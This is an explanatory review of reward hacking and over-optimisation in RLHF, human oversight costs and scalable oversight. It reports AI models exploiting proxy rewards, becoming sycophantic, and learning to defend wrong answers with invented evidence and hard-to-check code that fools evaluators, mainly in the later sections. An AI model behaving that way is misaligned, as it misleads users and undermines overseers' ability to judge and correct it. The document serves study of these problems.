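Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size and only β fell as size increased. More data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many distinct comparisons gave substantially better results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

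Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Because they tested only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model faster. They also warn that their scaling laws may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

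For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent over-optimisation, did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although it did raise the proxy reward. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending the run early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

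One riddle from the experiment shows errors that the average scores don't. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes. The gold reward model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, although the sponge is the right answer.

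The gold reward is only a stand-in for quality. It is the same kind of model as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much quality falls. The gold reward also doesn't capture errors in human judgement, such as when labellers choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward can be optimised without risk. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

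Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it rewards cleaning only the attic more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

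That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The second has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the two rewards now rank the robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can vary its probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models assign probabilities to their responses, so the result suggests that no imperfect reward model is completely safe. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions.

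Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem that shows this, with a corrected condition. A developer could therefore limit the choice to a few policies, but reinforcement learning searches a continuous range of policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach either one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and it is hackable only if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy.

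The two definitions can disagree about the same reward model. Top-swap, the reward model that swapped the scores of the best two of four answers, is hackable in the strict sense. But the expert scores its best policy at 80, up from 65 at the start, so it passes the milder test. The reward in the example with one overrated response fails both tests, since quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40. The milder definition is usually more useful to a developer because it tests whether training did harm rather than whether it was perfect.

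### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't limit the damage from the reward model's errors if those errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy learns to write such responses one time in a thousand, its average score rises by about 1.5, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses that score above a million one time in a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. Higher thresholds can make the KL penalty as small as desired for the same gain in score. True quality hardly changes, because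 nearly all of the policy's responses are the same as before.

When the distribution of scores has a light tail, raising the average through extreme scores requires too much KL divergence. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the average by 1 this way requires a KL divergence of about 1, however large t is.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly followed a rough bell curve. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible sequences, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

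According to another theorem by Kwa and colleagues, a KL penalty works if errors have a light tail and are independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Even if a reward model's errors average out to zero, they can do harm when their size depends on the quality of the response. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Above a certain score, every response is then a mediocre one that the model overrated, so selecting more strongly for high scores eventually brings quality back to average.

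Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem with heavy tails, but it can also remove the incentive to keep a bad outcome from getting worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose capped reward is the same for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO skips the reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

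With a loose constraint, quality peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then fell. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, was less affected. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the good fit is not evidence for that law over the quadratic.

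This happens because the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy should give to responses nobody has judged. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons. One labeller preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes these two equally likely, and it doesn't depend on the third response. A policy that writes each of the first two half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that writes each of them 1% of the time and the third 98% of the time. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

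Adding a correction for length changed how quality varied with KL divergence, but the policy still over-optimised. Within each model size, the policy's accuracy in predicting human choices had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it is harder for a policy to exploit all of them at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

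Suppose five reward models score a response 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean is 0.70, mostly because of the first model, which probably overrates the response. Using the lowest score as the reward gives −0.1, and subtracting half the variance (1.34) from the mean gives 0.03. Either rule removes most of the policy's incentive to write such responses.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 responses, and ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it entirely took a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting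 policy was clearly worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models five separate times. On held-out comparisons for summarisation and chat, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they ranked a different one first more than half the time.

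Pretraining matters more for the diversity of reward models in an ensemble than the fine-tuning that Coste and colleagues varied. In one summarisation test with best-of-n, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members also differed in pretraining.

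Ensembles help, but none prevented the overuse of lists or the doubling of summary length, because all the members of each ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with those features. An ensemble detects a mistake only if its members disagree about it. Far from the labelled data, reward models trained on the same comparisons can all be wrong in the same way.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three rules for combining scores are special cases or approximations of one formula, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over plausible scores r for a response. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. For values in between, the formula gives roughly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. With β = 1, the full formula gives 0.32 for the five scores above, while the variance rule gives 0.03,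 so the approximation can be far too pessimistic when a single score stands out.

But too much caution undervalues good responses and excludes them from training, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. A response can be unfamiliar because it exploits the reward model or because it is better than anything in the data, and giving unfamiliar responses low scores discourages both kinds. Ensembles also often require more compute for training or scoring, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

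### Keeping the policy close, or the reward model up to date

A KL penalty takes little compute, but answers can get worse even while the KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained with GRPO on legal reasoning for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, and the KL divergence was still below 0.01. These accuracies come from only 84 questions, but the decline was clear by the end of the run, when 141 of 320 held-out answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

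The KL divergence may be larger than the figure suggests, because GRPO software often reports the average per token. An average of 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 over an answer of 300 tokens. Either way, a developer can't choose a safe limit from the KL divergence alone, because the point at which quality falls depends on the reward model.

Another approach is to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues use their law to estimate the benefit of collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during a run. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add up to d, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in work by Wolf and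 colleagues, where retraining slowed over-optimisation but the gains shrank with each round.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model using the policy's internal states, which differed when the policy was exploiting the reward. This can help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but internal states don't show which of two unfamiliar responses people would prefer.

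### Stopping in time

Early stopping avoids the decline in quality by ending training near the peak. It needs no change to the algorithm. But the proxy reward keeps rising after the peak, so a developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop. A second reward model is an obvious choice, but it can miss the same errors as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons and a general language model not trained on those comparisons. They found more over-optimisation with the general model.

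A drop in quality doesn't always mean the peak has passed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of methods that select among responses without further training. Depending on the reward model's errors, true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. Stopping at the first drop would be right in some of these cases, but in the last it would miss the later rise.

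Human judges can provide the missing measure, but small declines take many judgements to detect. Suppose people prefer the policy's responses to a fixed set of alternatives 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 55% at the next. A developer would need about 780 independent comparisons at each checkpoint for that difference to be twice its standard error. Ten checkpoints would take about 7,800 comparisons, and on hard tasks each comparison may need an expert.

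## What a trustworthy human judgement costs

The human time needed to judge an AI system's work is the product of three numbers:

human hours = items judged × judges per item × hours per judgement.

Suppose one person judges 20,000 items, each either a single response or a comparison of two. At three minutes per item, the work takes 1,000 hours, or half a working year. At two hours per item, it takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, and having three people judge each item raises that to about 60 working years.

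Early RLHF projects needed little time for each judgement. OpenAI's labellers, for example, spent only a few minutes on each comparison of Reddit summaries. An expert needs much longer to judge a legal brief or a large code change, and a developer who allows only a few minutes will get less reliable judgements.

### How long experts take

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides some of the most detailed public measurements. It describes a test of AI models on professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the models and a professional.

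An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time. Professionals estimated that doing the task took them 404 minutes, and other experts checked their estimates. At the median wage for each occupation, grading cost $86 and doing the work cost $361. The researchers think these amounts are probably too low, because they recruited unusually experienced people.

For each task, three experts graded each of three samples of a model's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model took at least 1,980 hours, about one person's working year. A training set of 20,000 comparisons at 109 minutes each would take about 36,000 hours and cost $1.7 million.

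Even with that much time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers did on much shorter tasks. Some of the disagreement was probably about taste, since the experts also considered style and layout. The remaining disagreement is a reason to have several experts judge each item, which multiplies the hours needed.

Extra judges help only if their mistakes are independent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, so they did not average out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. A developer can look for such annotators by asking people the same question twice, but the repeat judgements also take time.

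Experts can also write rubrics for others to apply. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for medical conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. If each criterion took ten minutes to write and check, which is only a guess, the whole set took about 8,000 hours. A smaller part of the test uses only 34 criteria for 3,671 conversations, and several physicians validated those. Careful checking is much easier to pay for when there are so few criteria.

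The formula also leaves out the work of finding good judges and good tasks. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The 1,320 tasks then went through an average of five human reviews each, or 6,600 in total, before anyone graded a model's work.

### What developers pay

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human work, so most figures come from people who buy or sell it. Barber and Denain got information from 18 of them for an article published by Epoch AI, a research organisation. They asked about tasks for reinforcement learning, each of which combines a prompt with a grader, such as a set of tests or a rubric. Several people quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence.

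Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in making high prices look sensible. According to Barber and Denain, it estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on. If so, a $200 task with a faulty grader can waste computing worth twelve times its price. The argument is reasonable, but the $2,400 figure is uncertain. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize predicted that spending per task would grow about fivefold within a year, to a few thousand dollars.

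In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, another supplier claims that experts in its network worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full time. The company was describing how people build training environments, so judging responses may be only a small part of those hours.

Job adverts give a rough idea of pay. In July 2026 OpenTrain offered people $40 to $65 an hour to test models with hostile prompts and write rubrics. In August Corvi Careers (2026) listed a job for an engineer to build simulated office software at $120 an hour. At $40 to $120 an hour, 40,000 hours of work cost $1.6 million to $4.8 million.

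A leading developer can afford that. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, nearly 4,000 times the higher figure. Their interviewees were more worried about quality. One founder said finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher asked how a developer can be sure that contractors aren't just using language models to do the job. If they are, the developer isn't getting the independent expert check it paid for.

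### A budget for each action

Scalable oversight means finding ways to judge an AI system's actions that still work when the system is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the time people need to judge these actions is usually a more important limit than their ability to judge them. He thinks a system that takes a great many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time, is a more central problem than the one people often imagine, a system whose actions nobody can understand.

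A developer has to decide how much human time to spend on each action. A budget of 40,000 hours for a million actions allows 2.4 minutes each. If an AI agent adds a security hole that an expert would need two hours to find, a 2.4-minute check will probably miss it. The developer could instead spend two hours each on 2% of the actions and no time on the rest.

A discussion below the essay gives the example of an agent that has fixed a bug and submitted its code. The reviewer has to understand the purpose of the change, the tests and some of the surrounding code. She needs to know how good this fix is and whether it does any harm, but not what the best possible fix would be.

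Shlegeris expects much of the danger from AI to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He thinks a company that spent its whole budget examining one dangerous action by such a system would probably understand the action. But no company will spend that much on one action, so in practice oversight depends on what people can notice in the time they have.

Leike, by contrast, expected some work to eventually be beyond anyone's ability to assess. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to check on any possible budget, and for those the distinction makes no difference. He and Leike differ mainly in which problem they emphasise. Shlegeris bases his view on what he expects of early systems rather than on measurements. He suggests studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for instance when people search code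 for deliberately hidden flaws.

He also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. Throughput is the number of judgements a budget buys, and latency is the delay before each one arrives. More money can fix low throughput but often can't fix high latency.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, each of which needs scores for 1,000 new responses, and an expert takes 109 minutes to grade a response. At $86 each, the million grades cost $86 million, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's projected computing budget. But each step can't start until the previous step's responses have been graded. Even if 1,000 experts are available at every hour of the day, the run spends 76 days waiting for grades. Hiring more experts wouldn't shorten this wait, but using a reward model would avoid it.

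Latency also matters after training. If an agent has to wait for a person to approve each potentially dangerous action, it may sit idle most of the time, and its owner will be tempted to shorten the checks.

### When work arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Software companies already have this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the code. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

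The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. About 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
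| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%. But the number of pull requests grew faster than the hours for reviewing them, so the company had to use fewer human judges per pull request or less time per judgement, and it appears to have done both. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

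So far, there is little sign that this made the code worse. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code than to add features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people no longer looked for. Human reviewers' comments may also have mostly prevented slower kinds of damage, which ten months of data would not show.

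The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. It also measured code review, not labelling for training. But the incentives are similar, because a company that counts merged changes, or an AI developer that counts labels, sees the number rise and can easily miss that people are paying less attention to each one.

### What hurried judges let through

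Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two kinds of task with known correct answers, so that they could measure how often people were fooled. In one, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

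The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

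They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew the programming language. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions and programs for 250 problems, written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

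| Task and reward | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. They made these mistakes despite putting in effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before. They were also paid decently, earning $3 for a correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, which is $60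 or $30 an hour.

The time limit was very tight for the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, and most people need about 15 minutes to read that much. Evaluators had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent reasoning. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The researchers did not vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of the evaluators' mistakes more time would have prevented.

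Later work casts serious doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut each passage given to the policy so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. It cut short about a third of the programming problems too.

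Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could handle longer texts and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer language model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

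They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. So the evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this. It may be more relevant to tasks where the judge can't check the answer, because a reward model that never sees the evidence is in much the same position. The original paper's first author defended leaving out the passages by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

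*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern using a different method. After RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to give a false impression. So satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but the study doesn't measure how many of the misleading statements a careful judge would have caught.

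### Agreeable answers and long ones

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and human judgements encourage it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training AI to score well on models of these preferences sometimes made its responses less truthful.

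A slight bias in human judgements can have a large effect on the trained policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data shifts the reward and then the policy's behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time, which gives it a Bradley–Terry score 0.2 higher. If the starting policy wrote each answer half the time and the KL penalty coefficient β were 0.05, the best policy would write the agreeable answer 98% of the time. Collecting more judgements from the same people would measure the 55% more precisely but would not remove the bias.

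On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

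Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call".

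A thumbs-up takes a second and costs the developer nothing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, so developers can collect enormous numbers of these ratings. In this case, a few people who spent longer with the model noticed something that did not show up in the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. Users also have more reason than labellers to enjoy being agreed with, because they are often rating advice about their own lives.

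Judges in a hurry also tend to prefer long, confident answers. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were wordy or assertive, and one in which a model trained on readers' votes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality. If a policy learns to write answers twice as long, a judge with a fixed time limit also has half as much time to check each claim.

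Length and polish used to be useful evidence when people did their own writing. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers took a long, well-written manuscript as a sign of months of careful work, which was harmless while writing well took effort. AI can now produce such text on demand, so reviewers have to examine the research itself, and he proposes that they mostly ignore the writing. Labellers could do the same with an AI system's answers, but they would lose a shortcut that saved them a lot of time.

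### When checking is cheaper than doing

In GDPval, grading took 27% as long as doing the work. That sounds like a good bargain, but whether it saves any time depends on how often the work is good enough. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the task herself if she isn't satisfied. If checking takes R, doing the task takes H, and the model's work is acceptable with probability w, she spends on average

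R + (1 − w)H,

ignoring the few minutes that the model needs. This is less than H only if w is greater than R/H, which is 27% with GDPval's averages.

Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation for several models, counting a model's work as acceptable if graders preferred it to the professional's. GPT-4o's work was preferred 12.5% of the time, so experts using it would have been slower than experts working alone. GPT-5's work was preferred 39% of the time. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, but because someone has to check its work, experts using it would have been only 1.12 times as fast as experts working alone.

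Training works differently, because a rejected response is still useful. The judgement that it was bad is also a label, so each label takes human time R, however good the policy is.

Checking an answer takes much less time than producing it when the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. A programmer may need two days to find the cause of a crash, but a colleague can confirm it in ten minutes by changing one line and running the program again. Checking is also faster when the response points to its evidence, such as the page of a contract that contains a particular clause.

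The advantage is much smaller when the main risk is that something is missing. If a model writes a review of the research on a drug, an expert can check the cited studies one by one. But to find out whether the review left out an important study, she has to search for studies herself, which is most of the original job. Checking a data analysis also means redoing most of the work if the model may have made a wrong choice early on that doesn't show in the final report.

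Checking also takes more time because some mistakes are rare but serious. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 3% of ratings, the experts called GPT-5's work catastrophic, meaning that using it could have done real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% or so, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. A quick check may be enough to estimate a model's average quality, but finding the few dangerous cases requires reading every response carefully. The estimates of time saved don't account for the harm that a missed case could do.

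Good work can take longer to check than bad work, because a reviewer who only has to decide whether it is correct can stop at the first mistake. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and each takes a minute to check. If the policy that wrote it has a 5% chance of getting each step wrong, the reviewer spends about 20 minutes on average. If a better policy has a 0.1% chance, she spends about 95 minutes, almost five times as long, and nine times out of ten she reaches the end without finding a mistake.

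A developer can save time by having the same expert judge several responses to one prompt. Much of the work in a GDPval task is reading the request and its reference files, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get faster as an expert gets to know a task. If reading took 80 of the 109 minutes and judging the response took 29 (an invented split), an expert could judge eight responses in 312 minutes, or 39 minutes each. Training needs comparisons between responses to the same prompt anyway. But an expert who misunderstands the request may get all eight judgements wrong in the same way.

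## Whether the need for human time must grow

The case for expecting human time to grow along with AI systems has five steps:

1. Every response that the policy writes during training needs a reward.
2. A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people have judged.
3. Training moves the policy away from those responses.
4. Developers therefore have to keep collecting fresh judgements.
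5. Each judgement takes longer as tasks get longer.

Even if all five steps are right, the total number of human hours may not grow. If each judgement takes eight times as long but the developer needs only an eighth as many, the total stays the same. So the argument depends on how many fresh judgements the developer needs, which none of the five steps establishes.

The first step is true but has little effect on human time, because a reward model can supply nearly all the rewards, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. Scoring ten times as many summaries would not in itself have required more labelling, only more computing.

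### How far a judgement carries

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a reward model can only represent a straight-line relationship between length and quality. If all the labelled answers have 100 to 200 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, and training pushes the policy towards answers of 600 words or more. A few hundred labels on 600-word answers would make the line slope downwards, whereas a million more labels on short answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

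Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they can't match human judgement exactly either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that whenever a reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, its best fit depends on which policy wrote the labelled responses. RLHF with labels on the starting policy's responses may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

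Ye and Benton tested this with the reward models from their story-writing experiment. The first version had learned only from an expert's grades of the starting policy's stories. The second and third had also learned from grades of stories by partly trained policies. The researchers then trained the starting policy again with each version. All three versions agreed with the expert about equally well at first, but after several hundred steps the later two agreed better. Training with either of those two improved the policy as much as training directly on the expert's grades had, but training with the first version did not.

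This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, although the later reward models had also learned from more grades, which may explain part of the difference. But the result also weakens the fourth step, because each later reward model guided a whole new training run without fresh grades. A developer may therefore be able to reuse judgements once they cover the responses that training leads to.

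The third step is true of any training that works, since a policy has to change to improve. It is less clear how often that change requires new labels. A reward model only has to be accurate on the responses the current policy writes, and only until the next labels arrive. If the policy finds a way to exploit it, the exploit shows up in the next batch of responses, people mark it down, and the developer retrains the reward model. On this view, an exploitable reward model is mainly a reason to collect more labels. The opposing view is that the policy may find so many exploits that people can't correct them one batch at a time.

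Developers can also look for signs that they need fresh labels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement among verifiers and looking for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. These signals come mostly from computation, so people can spend their time on the responses that look suspicious.

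### What ten times as many comparisons buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. People compare M pairs, and the policy can move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. The average quality of its responses can then rise by at most

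σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives the two limits separately. For the limit from K, it starts with a policy that picks responses without regard to quality, so the quality of its responses follows the bell curve. A standard inequality shows that moving a KL divergence of K from this policy can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

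M limits how good the policy can be because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the comparisons gives average quality in expectation. The best possible policy therefore picks the best of about 2pM responses. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

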